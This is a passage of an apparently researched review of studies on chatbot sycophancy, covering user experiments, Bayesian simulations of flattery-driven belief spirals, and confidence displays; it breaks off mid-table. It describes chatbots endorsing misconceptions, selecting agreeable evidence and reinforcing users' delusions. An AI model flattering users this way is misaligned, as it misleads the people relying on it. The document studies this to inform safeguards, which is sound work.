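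The obvious way to reconcile the two studies is that people can spot flattery more easily when it produces a wrong date than when it concerns a quarrel with a friend. A quarrel has no correct answer to check against, and the chatbot usually hears only the user's side. People may also want different things, since someone who asks when Napoleon died has no use for agreement, while someone upset about an argument may partly want support.

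But the studies also used very different comparison groups. Carro compared the sycophantic chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT. In their live conversations, Cheng and colleagues compared theirs with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have rated the harsh chatbot lower rather than rating the sycophantic one higher. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

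Carro describes her chatbot's agreement as highly exaggerated. She also excluded 70 of 170 submissions, some of them because the chatbot had answered accurately when it was supposed to agree, so the remaining users saw unusually consistent flattery. The most likely explanation of the conflict still seems to be that trust is sensitive to errors users can check, but the direct evidence for this comes from only about 50 people.

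### Mistakes the user shares

People can use the right answer to spot a sycophantic chatbot only if they know it or find it out. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied people who didn't know it. They asked 24 undergraduates, all fairly new to machine learning, to fix two programs that made poor predictions, each with four planted errors. The students spent 10 to 15 minutes on each program, using a highly sycophantic chatbot for one and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other.

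The two chatbots performed about equally well on open questions. But when a student's question contained a misconception, the sycophantic chatbot usually endorsed it, while the other usually corrected it. For instance, one student believed that a program wasn't overfitting (learning its training examples too closely to do well on new ones) because it used only six features of the data. The less sycophantic chatbot told the student that the program was overfitting, and the student ignored the advice.

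On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, which was indistinguishable from no improvement. Yet they rated the two about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. When Bo and colleagues asked whether the chatbots had differed, 12 of the 24 students had noticed no difference, seven described one related to sycophancy, and five mentioned another, such as formatting or tone.

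The students noticed some differences between the chatbots. They rated the less sycophantic one higher for suggesting alternatives and thought their programs had improved more with it. But many blamed themselves for the difference. One student blamed a poor result on having asked the sycophantic chatbot uninformed questions, and another thought it had offered no alternatives because the questions weren't open enough.

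Much of this sycophancy was what Ye and colleagues call explicit, since the chatbot openly agreed with a false claim. People can still miss explicit sycophancy if they believe the claim themselves, because the chatbot appears to be confirming something true. Similarly, the woman with the two debts can see that the chatbot approved her plan, but she would have to know that interest rates matter more than the size of a debt to see anything wrong with that.

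A chatbot can also mislead without stating anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and asked them to work out the rule with the help of GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but people often guess a narrower rule first, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants saw three numbers that fitted the rule, stated a guess and rated their confidence. The way the chatbot chose the numbers varied by group.

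| How the chatbot chose its examples | People who found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the person's guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as people who used the default model. Their average confidence fell sharply, while the default model's users became slightly more confident on average, even though about 94% of them failed to find the rule. A fifth group used a chatbot that was told to praise their thinking but was given no instructions about examples, and 11.8% of them found the rule. Praise therefore did no obvious extra harm, and the choice of examples seems to have mattered more.

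Some arithmetic shows why such examples are convincing. Suppose a woman thinks the rule is equally likely to be "any three even numbers" or "even numbers that go up by two", and that one in 20 sets of three even numbers goes up by two. If the chatbot picks at random from the sets that fit the rule, it is 20 times as likely to show her 8, 10 and 12 if the narrower rule is true. Seeing them should raise her confidence in that rule from 50% to about 95% (20/21), and a second such example should raise it to 99.8% (400/401). But if the chatbot picks examples to match her guess, she would see numbers like these under either rule, so her confidence should stay at 50%. If it rises anyway, her reasoning is sound, but she has wrongly assumed that the examples were picked at random.

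Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Call what a user has already seen d₀ and the chatbot's next example d₁. Suppose users state each hypothesis h as often as they think it likely to be true, and the chatbot draws its example from the stated hypothesis instead of from reality. Then, averaged over users and examples,

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

An example leaves users' average belief in any hypothesis unchanged, so as a group they have learned nothing. But each user tends to become more certain of their own guess as the examples accumulate. The users in this argument are not vain or looking for reassurance, so a warning against flattery would not address the problem. They would need to know that the chatbot selects its examples to fit what they have told it.

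People in the experiment were not asked whether they had noticed the agreement-seeking, though the rise in average confidence suggests that many hadn't. The experiment also doesn't show why the default model behaved as it did. The cause may have been a tendency to please people, or the model may have treated a stated guess as a request for examples of it. The task was abstract and had low stakes, and people might be harder or easier to mislead about a long-held belief.

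### When sycophantic advice still helps

None of these experiments had a group that worked without a chatbot. They show that a sycophantic chatbot is worse than a franker or more neutral one, but a person who fails to notice the sycophancy could still be better off than with no chatbot.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with about 1,500 Americans. Each person made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and what tax somebody owes. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either right away or after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes.

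The chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it favoured the person's leaning, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported that leaning. It was also more flattering than critical in all 30 decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found that the chatbot's sycophancy was about average.

Even so, the conversations moved people away from their first leanings. People who began by leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than similar people who had no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

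The likely reason is that 38% of the considerations did not support the choice the person was leaning towards, and some of them were new to the person. For example, someone leaning towards giving a stranger most of her money might mainly read about why generosity is admirable, but also learn that the money could get lost on the way. In line with this, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on decisions with a right answer. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed it to be more sycophantic, it brought people's decisions closer together by a smaller amount, but still did not push them significantly further apart than having no chatbot.

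This is good evidence that ordinary sycophancy need not make advice worthless, and it counts against warnings that merely make people ignore the chatbot. It does not show that sycophancy is harmless, because the more sycophantic version had a weaker moderating effect, and a less sycophantic one might have had a stronger effect. Where there was no right answer, moving away from a first leaning was not necessarily an improvement, although people felt more confident in their decisions.

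The result also may not apply to quarrels. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had formed their leanings minutes earlier, on questions that mostly had little to do with their self-image. Cheng and colleagues' participants were defending their own past behaviour, and the sycophantic chatbot had instructions to treat that behaviour as justified. It was also less likely than the critical chatbot to mention the other person's point of view, which might have changed participants' minds.

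### What gives sycophancy away

People who catch a chatbot flattering them often do so by asking about something they already know. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects accounts from ChatGPT users, some of whom noticed excessive praise for writing they could judge themselves. Others compared ChatGPT's answers with those of other models, a search engine or books. Because these accounts come from people who did notice, they show how users can detect flattery but not how often they do.

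Bo and colleagues found that students who knew more about machine learning were no more likely to notice the sycophancy, although expertise ought to help for the reason just given, as one student in the debugging experiment said. All the students were near-beginners, so the experiment provides little evidence about real experts, who would presumably recognise when the model endorsed a beginner's mistake.

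Knowing that chatbots flatter people seems to help surprisingly little. Twelve of the 24 students described chatbots in everyday life that had given inconsistent answers in order to agree with them. Only four of those 12 identified the sycophantic chatbot in the experiment, compared with three of the other 12. These numbers are tiny, but in a much larger sample, Conlon and Schwardmann found that the chatbot's effect on decisions did not differ significantly between people who named flattery as a drawback of AI tools and people who didn't. A notice telling users only that chatbots tend to agree with them may therefore repeat what many already know but don't apply.

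People notice agreement-seeking more easily when it is excessive. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not know that some of their chatbots had been told to be more sycophantic, but they found those chatbots less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use them again, though the evidence for that is weaker. The complaints about a "yes man" in Sun and Wang's experiment and the loss of trust in Carro's exaggeratedly sycophantic chatbot fit this pattern.

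But a user who relies on excess as a cue will miss moderate sycophancy. If a company responded to complaints by removing its chatbot's gushing praise but not its tendency to agree, the sycophancy would be harder to notice and the chatbot would be no more accurate. If Sun and Wang are right about quiet agreement, users might well trust it more.

In Sun and Wang's experiment, the adaptive chatbots went from a balanced overview to one-sided support within minutes, but people rated them only 0.57 points higher out of 7 for adjusting their opinions. A change of position should be the clearest sign of agreement-seeking, since a chatbot that takes both sides of a question can't be right both times. But the chatbots moved towards the user's own view, so it may have looked as if good arguments had persuaded them.

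The change is much harder to explain away when a user sees the chatbot agree with opposite views, but someone who sticks to one opinion won't see this unless she sets up the contradiction herself. The woman with the two debts could start a new conversation and say she plans to pay off the card first. If the chatbot praises that plan just as warmly, she will know that its praise was no evidence that the first plan was good. Some of the ChatGPT users discovered the problem this way, when the answer changed with the framing of the question.

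Besides informing people, a notice could suggest that they try this test. They might not bother, and Koyuturk and colleagues detected no improvement in decisions when they taught people related techniques in a small experiment. But the test requires no expertise and works on questions with no right answer.

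## Could a perfectly rational user correct for a known flatterer?

The people in these experiments may have failed to correct for flattery because they were careless, enjoyed the praise or didn't know what to do with a vague warning. A mathematical model can assume a user with none of these failings. If even that user couldn't correct for a flatterer she knew about, no label would be good enough. If she could, the problem is in the information labels give or in how people use them.

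Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built such a model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* to explain cases in which people came to hold outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. One accountant, Eugene Torres, started using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. The paper's result comes from simulations rather than a proof, and it is much more encouraging for users who know about the flattery than the press coverage suggested. A typical headline, from The Decoder, was *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*.

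### How the model works

The conversation is about a claim, H, which is either true or false. Suppose H is "the vaccine is safe", H is true, and the user starts out 50% sure of it. Each round has four steps.

1. The user states a view, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that the vaccine is safe, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The bot sees two pieces of evidence, such as two news stories. Each has a 3/5 chance of favouring the truth and a 2/5 chance of favouring the falsehood.
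3. The bot reports one piece of evidence. With probability π, it gives whatever best supports the view she has just stated. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it accurately.
4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The bot agrees with her more often than the evidence warrants, but it doesn't promote any particular view. π measures how often it aims to agree. As a rough guide, Chandra and colleagues cite measurements by Fanous and colleagues (2025) that put π between 50% and 70% for real chatbots.

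The analysis covers two kinds of bot and two kinds of user. An inventing bot makes up evidence when it flatters, while a selecting bot reports only true evidence but chooses the more agreeable piece. A naive user reasons perfectly but takes every reply as impartial. An informed user knows how the bot works but not how often it flatters (π). She starts by treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then infers π and H together from the replies.

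### What one reply is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, is easiest to state using odds. Someone who is 50% sure has odds of 1 to 1, and someone who is 99% sure has odds of 99 to 1. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds on a view by the probability of seeing that evidence if the view is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if the view is wrong.

The naive user thinks she is seeing a randomly chosen piece of evidence. When it supports her view, she multiplies the odds on that view by (3/5)/(2/5), or 1.5.

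This update is too large if the bot always flatters her with true evidence. Such a bot agrees whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence supports her. The chance of that is 1 − (2/5)² = 0.84 if she is right and 1 − (3/5)² = 0.64 if she is wrong, so agreement should multiply the odds in favor of her view by 0.84/0.64, or about 1.31. When this bot disagrees, both pieces of evidence must have gone against her, and the odds against her view should rise by a factor of (3/5)²/(2/5)² = 2.25. If the bot always invents agreement, it agrees whether she is right or wrong, so the factor is 1 and her odds should not change.

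| How the bot behaves | Agreement multiplies the odds on her view by | Disagreement multiplies the odds against her view by |
|---|---|---|
| Never flatters | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Flatters half the time, selecting true evidence | 1.38 | 1.71 |
| Always flatters, selecting true evidence | 1.31 | 2.25 |
| Flatters half the time, inventing evidence | 1.14 | 1.50 |
| Always flatters, inventing evidence | 1.00 | (never disagrees) |

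An informed user should therefore discount agreement and, with a selecting bot, give disagreement more weight than she otherwise would. If a warning made her take every reply less seriously, she would give too little weight to disagreements, which are the most useful replies she gets.

### Naive users

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each value of π, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted how many led the user to become 99% sure of the falsehood at any point. For a naive user, that takes 12 more replies in favour of the falsehood than against it, since 99% certainty means odds of 99 to 1, and 1.5¹¹ is about 86 while 1.5¹² is about 130.

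With an impartial bot, this happened very rarely. With the inventing bot, it became more common as π rose, and at π = 1 it happened in half of all conversations. Even at π = 0.1, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial bot.

The cause is a feedback loop. Suppose the bot invents flattering evidence 80% of the time, and its other replies favour the truth 60% of the time. If p is the user's confidence in the truth, the chance that the next reply favours the truth is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8p, which is below 50% when p is below 47.5%. A single misleading reply takes her from 50% to 40%. She then states the false view more often than the true one, the bot supports what she states, and her belief tends to drift further from the truth. Users whose first reply favours the truth drift towards it just as quickly.

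Chandra and colleagues also tested a bot that invented evidence at random, regardless of what the user had said, to check that the agreement mattered and not just the false evidence. The random bot misled naive users too, but less often than the flattering bot at every value of π above zero.

Restricting the bot to true evidence helped but did not solve the problem. When a selecting bot flatters 80% of the time, the user's beliefs start drifting toward the falsehood only once her confidence in the truth falls below about 24%. For a selecting bot that always flatters, the model's rules imply that about 15% of naive users would eventually become 99% sure of the falsehood, compared with 50% for the inventing bot.

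That figure depends heavily on the bot having only two pieces of evidence to choose from, a number Chandra and colleagues picked to keep the simulation simple. A real chatbot can draw on far more facts. With ten to choose from, a selecting bot would find something agreeable more than 99% of the time even when the user was wrong. Its agreement should then multiply the odds that the user is right by only about 1.006, and a naive user would be almost as badly off as with a bot that made everything up.

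### Informed users

Users who knew the bot might flatter them became 99% sure of the falsehood far less often. In Chandra and colleagues' plots, the rates for informed users fit on a scale that stops at 1.5%, while those for naive users require a scale that runs past 50%.

Flattery still had some effect on informed users. With the inventing bot, they went wrong significantly more often than with an impartial bot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. From 0.6 upwards the rate declined, because flattery that frequent is easy to detect. The user then discounts most of what the bot tells her, so her belief stays close to 50% and she avoids delusion but learns little about the vaccine.

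With the selecting bot, the rate kept rising with π and was significantly above the baseline from 0.2 upwards. The bot that told only the truth was therefore more dangerous to informed users than the one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suggest that flattery is harder to detect when a bot selects facts than when it invents them, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose a user is undecided and states each view half the time. An impartial bot will agree with her in 50% of rounds, a selecting bot that always flatters in 74%, and an inventing one in 100%. Over ten rounds, the inventing bot would agree every time, which is strong evidence of flattery because an impartial bot would do so in only about one in 1,000 conversations. The selecting bot would typically agree about seven times, which is much weaker evidence because an impartial bot would agree at least that often in 17%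 of conversations.

A second reason is probably that a selecting bot still passes on real information, so its users become confident more often, and a small share of confident people are wrong. A user who knew for certain that the bot always flattered with true evidence would learn faster from it than from an impartial bot. She would need roughly 39 to 47 rounds on average to become 99% sure of the truth, compared with about 57, because each reply reflects two pieces of evidence instead of one. This advantage also depends on the bot having few facts to choose from, and it would disappear if the bot had ten. Flattery can still mislead a user who doesn't know how much the bot flatters.

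### Why the risk is at most about 1%

If the vaccine is safe, an informed user's risk of ever becoming 99% sure that it is dangerous is at most 1/99, or about 1.01%. To see why, imagine 20,000 informed users, each with a bot whose π is drawn at random from the range she considers possible. The vaccine is safe for 10,000 of them and dangerous for the other 10,000. Because these users reason perfectly from correct assumptions, those who at some point become 99% sure that it is dangerous are right, on average, at least 99 times for every time they are wrong. At most 10,000 can be right, so on average at most 10,000/99, or about 101, of the 10,000 users for whom the vaccine is safe become 99% sure that it is dangerous.

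The general result is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains that a gambler making a sequence of fair bets has at most a 50% chance of ever doubling their money. By the same reasoning, the chance of ever multiplying it by 99 is at most 1/99. The inequality applies here because an informed user's odds on the falsehood behave like money in a fair game, as *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proves for odds of this kind.

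One round shows why. Suppose the user knows that her bot always flatters with true evidence, and she states the false view. The bot agrees with probability 0.64, which multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 0.84/0.64. It disagrees with probability 0.36, which multiplies them by 0.16/0.36. The average factor is

0.64 × (0.84/0.64) + 0.36 × (0.16/0.36) = 0.84 + 0.16 = 1.

A naive user in the same position multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. The average factor is 0.64 × 1.5 + 0.36/1.5 = 1.2, so her odds on the falsehood grow by an average of 20% each time she states it. This is not a fair game, so the limit doesn't apply to her.

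The limit holds however long the conversation lasts and whether the bot invents evidence or selects it. It applies to the average risk over π, the rate of flattery, so the risk can be above 1% at some rates if it is lower at others. A scale of up to 1.5% is consistent with that. Even a user who knew the bot was impartial would face a risk of just under 0.8%, because random evidence sometimes points the wrong way for a long time.

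So the warning removes most of the risk for an ideal reasoner. At π = 0.8, for example, it cuts the risk from nearly half to 1.5% at most. Chandra and colleagues are right that awareness doesn't entirely remove the effect of sycophancy, and they point out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. But they chose the model's settings to be plausible, not to match data, so a 1% rate in the simulation doesn't estimate how many real users would be deluded. An occasional confident mistake also doesn't show that the user failed to correct for the bias, because even a well-calibrated user is wrong 1% of the time when she is 99% sure.

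### The prosecutor and the judge

Chandra and colleagues compare their result to Bayesian persuasion, a theory that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. The theory shows that someone who controls which evidence a rational person sees can influence her decisions even if she knows exactly how they chose it.

Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. A prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows this, so she correctly puts each incriminated defendant's chance of guilt at 50% and convicts. She convicts 60 people, but would have convicted only 30 if the investigation had revealed the whole truth.

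The prosecutor can't change the judge's average belief, which is still 30% (60 defendants at 50% and 40 at zero). He can only make her belief reach the threshold for conviction more often, and how much he gains depends on that threshold. If the judge required 99% certainty, the counting argument above would allow at most 30/99, or about 0.3, wrongful convictions per 100 defendants instead of 30. The comparison with chatbots is sound, but a warned user faces little risk at the 99% threshold used in the simulations. The risk is greater if she acts on weaker beliefs, because the upper limit on her chance of ever becoming 90% sure of a falsehood is 1/9, or 11%.

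The judge also does no worse than she would have without the investigation, since she decides 70 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. An informed user can likewise ignore the bot whenever its replies are worthless, so she can't expect to lose by listening. This counts against the view that disclosure leaves people worse off, at least for ideal reasoners and as long as the company doesn't respond by making the bot more biased.

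### Whether a warned user misleads her friends

Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, repeated the simulations with 50 rounds and counted only users who were deluded at the end. With the inventing bot at π = 0.8, 44.5% of naive users were deluded at that point. The rate among informed users stayed below 0.2% at every value of π. This is consistent with the 1% limit, since some users who reach 99% confidence in the falsehood later recover.

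Konigsberg then had each user talk for ten rounds with a friend who assumed she was an ordinary honest informant. He measured how much less confident of the truth this friend ended up than a friend whose informant had used an impartial bot. At π = 0.8, the loss was 9.8 percentage points if the user was naive and 9.4 if she was informed. He concludes that informed users protect themselves but pass on nearly as much bias as naive ones. He attributes this to the informed users' moderate views, which sound reasonable, so friends don't think to question them.

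The simulation doesn't support that explanation, because the friend in it never questions anyone, moderate or not. The similar losses have a simpler cause. Under the model's rules, a friend who talks to someone certain of the truth ends up about 65% sure of it on average, and a friend who talks to someone undecided ends up at 50%. A heavily flattered but informed user is close to undecided, so her friend misses information that an impartial bot would have supplied. The naive user's friend loses a similar amount on average, but only because some naive users confidently pass on the truth and others the falsehood. The two situations score nearly the same on Konigsberg's measure, though only the second spreads delusion.

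His results for selecting bots are more informative. With naive users, the friend's loss at π = 1 was 1.6 points for the selecting bot, compared with 11.4 for the inventing bot. With informed users, the selecting bot caused a loss indistinguishable from zero, and at several values of π the friend was slightly closer to the truth than with an impartial bot. Konigsberg attributes this improvement to chance because he had only 800 runs per setting. The improvement may be partly real, since true evidence from a recognised flatterer can be worth more in this model than evidence from an impartial bot.

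### What real users lack

The ideal user in Chandra and colleagues' paper is best described as someone who learns as much as possible from a sycophantic chatbot at the least risk, which she can do because she knows things that real users don't. Chandra and colleagues treat her as an upper limit on how well people could resist the chatbot, which isn't quite right, because a stubborn person who never changes her mind can't be persuaded of anything.

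The perfectly rational user knows exactly how strongly each piece of evidence bears on the question, and that every reply is based on new evidence. A real chatbot may make the same point five times in different words, and a user who counts it as five points will become too confident even if she has allowed for flattery. The perfectly rational user also knows that the bot chooses its replies either at random or to please her. A user who has only read that a chatbot "may agree with you even when you are wrong" knows much less, and can't work out a factor of 1.31 from that warning.

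The ideal user also starts at 50%, whereas people often bring a chatbot a belief they already hold. The limit on the risk grows with the starting odds, so for an informed user who is already 90% sure of a falsehood (odds of 9 to 1), it is 9/99, or about 9%. Batista and Griffiths point out that people, unlike the ideal user, also tend to look for cases that fit the idea they are testing, so they would see a slanted sample of the evidence even if the bot were impartial.

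People have some of the skill the model calls for. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on how well AI agents resist manipulation, summarises research on humans and reports that a Bayesian model of the adviser's motives best describes how people weigh advice from someone trying to influence them. But it also cites evidence that listeners fail to guard against speakers who exploit the way listeners interpret them. The informed user needs about the same depth of reasoning as guarding against such speakers would take, because she must picture a bot that chooses its replies for their effect on someone who trusts it.

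Suspicion alone is evidently not enough. Chat transcripts show that Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but the human experiments with warning labels would lead us to expect it.

Real conversations also show signs of the feedback loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses chat logs in which users expressed delusions, many of them about the chatbot being sentient. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages, and users did so in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. The logs include only conversations in which users expressed delusions, so they can't show how common such loops are.

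*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) models the feedback loop for a user who is not perfectly rational. The strength of the feedback is the bot's tendency to echo her multiplied by her liking for flattery. Below a threshold, her natural scepticism brings her back to an undecided state. Above it, her belief settles at one extreme or the other, and only strong outside evidence can dislodge it. If she is indifferent to flattery, the product is zero, so being informed works by definition in this model. The exception is a bot that selects true evidence, because its influence depends on how much weight she gives to the sources it cites, and she may trust those even if she dislikes flattery.

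Ghosh and colleagues also recommend a version of the opposite-plan test, in which the user opens several separate conversations while she is still undecided and leans a slightly different way in each. The test works whether the model selects true facts or invents false ones, because the user compares two selections instead of judging one alone. But she has to do it early, since someone who is already 99% sure has little reason to open a second conversation.

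## Do displays of uncertainty help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

A confidence score can help users decide which answers to doubt, but only if it tends to be higher when the model is right. A general warning can't do this because it applies equally to every answer.

### What an accurate score can add

A hypothetical model answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and gets 70 right. The screen labels 50 of its answers "high confidence" and the other 50 "low confidence". If the labels are informative, 45 of the high-confidence answers might be right and only 25 of the low-confidence ones. If the labels are unrelated to correctness, each group contains 35 right answers. The table shows how many questions a user would get right under three strategies.

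| Strategy | Informative labels | Meaningless labels |
|---|---|---|
| Follow every answer | 70 | 70 |
| Follow "high", choose the other option on "low" | 70 | 50 |
| Follow "high", work out "low" alone (60% right) | 75 | 65 |

With informative labels, a user who follows the second strategy accepts 64% of the right answers and 17% of the wrong ones. Her d′ is 1.33, compared with 0.76 for the unwarned user in the first worked example. Yet she gets no more questions right than someone who follows the model blindly, because half the answers she rejects were right. On a question with two options, a calibrated score never falls below 50%, so it can show her which answers to check more carefully but never that the other option is more likely to be right. She needs some knowledge of her own to use the score to get more questions right.

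Meaningless labels do harm under either selective strategy, because they lead her to reject or redo answers that were as good as the rest.

### Pilots and census records

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. The half who received continual updates on the aid's confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice than the half who knew only how reliable it was overall. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working.

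That last result suggests the scores helped because the pilots could see how the aircraft was responding, which gave them other evidence to act on when the aid's confidence was low.

People in a later experiment had much less to rely on besides the AI. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether individuals in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000, using eight facts such as age, occupation and years of education. Participants made a prediction, received help from an AI and then chose between their own prediction and the AI's. Half also saw an accurate score for how often the AI was right about similar individuals, for example eight times out of ten.

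People who saw the AI's confidence scores relied on it more when its confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see them relied on it about equally at every level. The scores had the intended effect on reliance, but they didn't make final predictions more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues think this happened because people and the AI found the same cases hard. When the AI was confident, people had usually reached the same answer already, so the score could seldom help them correct a mistake. When it was unsure, they were unsure too. People averaged 65% accuracy alone and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. Someone who distrusted a prediction with a score of 55% therefore had no better answer to replace it with.

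The researchers had tried to give some participants an advantage by training a second model without marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and telling them it had been left out. But leaving it out lowered the model's accuracy by only about one percentage point, so the participants' extra knowledge was of little use. The experiment, with 36 people in each half, may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

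### Learning what a score means

People can interpret a confidence score very well if they get enough feedback. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence score. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could know or look up the answers. People judged whether each answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgement and then found out whether they were correct.

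The AI was right 70% of the time. Its right answers had scores between 45% and 85%, and its wrong answers had scores between 20% and 55%. The best strategy was to accept every answer with a score of at least 45%, which would give the correct judgement about 91% of the time. In one version of the experiment, people who saw only scores of this kind were correct 92% of the time, about the same as the best strategy. They knew nothing about the subject, so their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones came entirely from the display.

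Other participants also saw some wrong answers with scores of at least 70%. After five of these, people bet less, and they were still betting less in the last 20 questions, at 5.3 cents on average compared with 6.8. By then their judgement had nearly recovered, to 90% correct, so they could tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as anyone else. Measuring only their trust would not have shown this.

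In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested misleading confidence labels on a task where people could reason for themselves. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People answered, saw an AI's suggestion labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was a script that answered ten of the puzzles correctly. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with what the researchers call well-calibrated labels, and by 2 points on puzzles with miscalibrated ones.

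Every participant saw both types of label, so this was not a comparison between a good display and a bad one. The researchers called a label calibrated if it marked a right answer high or a wrong answer low, and miscalibrated if it did the reverse. Calibration usually describes many answers together. A calibrated model that gives ten answers at 90% confidence should get one of them wrong, and the researchers would call the label on that answer miscalibrated. Even an excellent display will therefore produce some labels of the type that brought almost no benefit.

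Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, and no group received the advice without labels, so the experiment can't show how much of the 20 points came from the labels and how much from the advice or the choice of puzzles. But it gives good evidence that people follow such labels, whether or not the labels are correct. Participants were much more likely to reject right advice when its label was low, and more likely to accept wrong advice when its label was high. On a four-point scale, they rated high-confidence advice 0.61 points more useful than low-confidence advice, but rated advice with a correct label only 0.12 points more useful than advice with a misleading one.

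### Doubt expressed in words

A chatbot can also express doubt in the answer itself, and small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this for answers that began with various phrases, and found rates of 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Even phrases that seem nearly interchangeable had quite different rates, such as 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, so each probably comes from only about 25 responses, and some of these differences may be chance.

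Kim, Liao and colleagues tested similar wording with medical questions in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024). Villavicencio, Pan and Wang report in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) that "I'm not sure, but..." made people in this study rely less on the model when it was wrong, and that an impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well. The two versions convey much the same information, so people may take a speaker's admission of uncertainty more seriously than a remark about the state of knowledge.

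*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. People tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence reduced this overestimation and helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their reliability that their usual explanations left out.

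Expressions of certainty help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the model uses them more often when it is right. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested this with three models from 2024 on about 7,500 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. GPT-4o was wrong in 11% of its strongly worded English answers, compared with roughly 19% overall, so its wording gave users some information about whether it was right. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, was wrong in 38% of its strongly worded English answers and roughly 41% overall, so users would have learned almost nothing from its wording.

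The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three language pairs: English with French, German or Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. They also gave Japanese hedges less weight than the equivalent English ones, so models' more frequent hedging in Japanese may not protect users.

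The researchers multiply the reliance rate by the error rate to estimate how often someone would accept a wrong answer that GPT-4o had worded strongly. The result is about 7% in English (0.66 × 0.11) and 12% in Japanese (0.79 × 0.15). The estimate assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones, which would be true only if they had no other way to spot an error. In this task they had none, because the answer itself was missing.

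Rathi and colleagues also cite evidence that people rely on a plain statement even more than on one that expresses certainty. Models seldom express doubt unless asked, so a user who sees no hedge may assume there is no reason to doubt the answer.

### Whole answers, reasoning steps and single words

A chatbot's answer often contains several claims, and a single score can't show which of them is doubtful, so Villavicencio and colleagues tested more detailed displays. They asked 192 people to judge eight answers to hard medical questions, four right and four wrong, written beforehand by GPT-4o-mini. One group saw no display of uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. Everyone could follow links or search the web.

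| | No display | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Single words |
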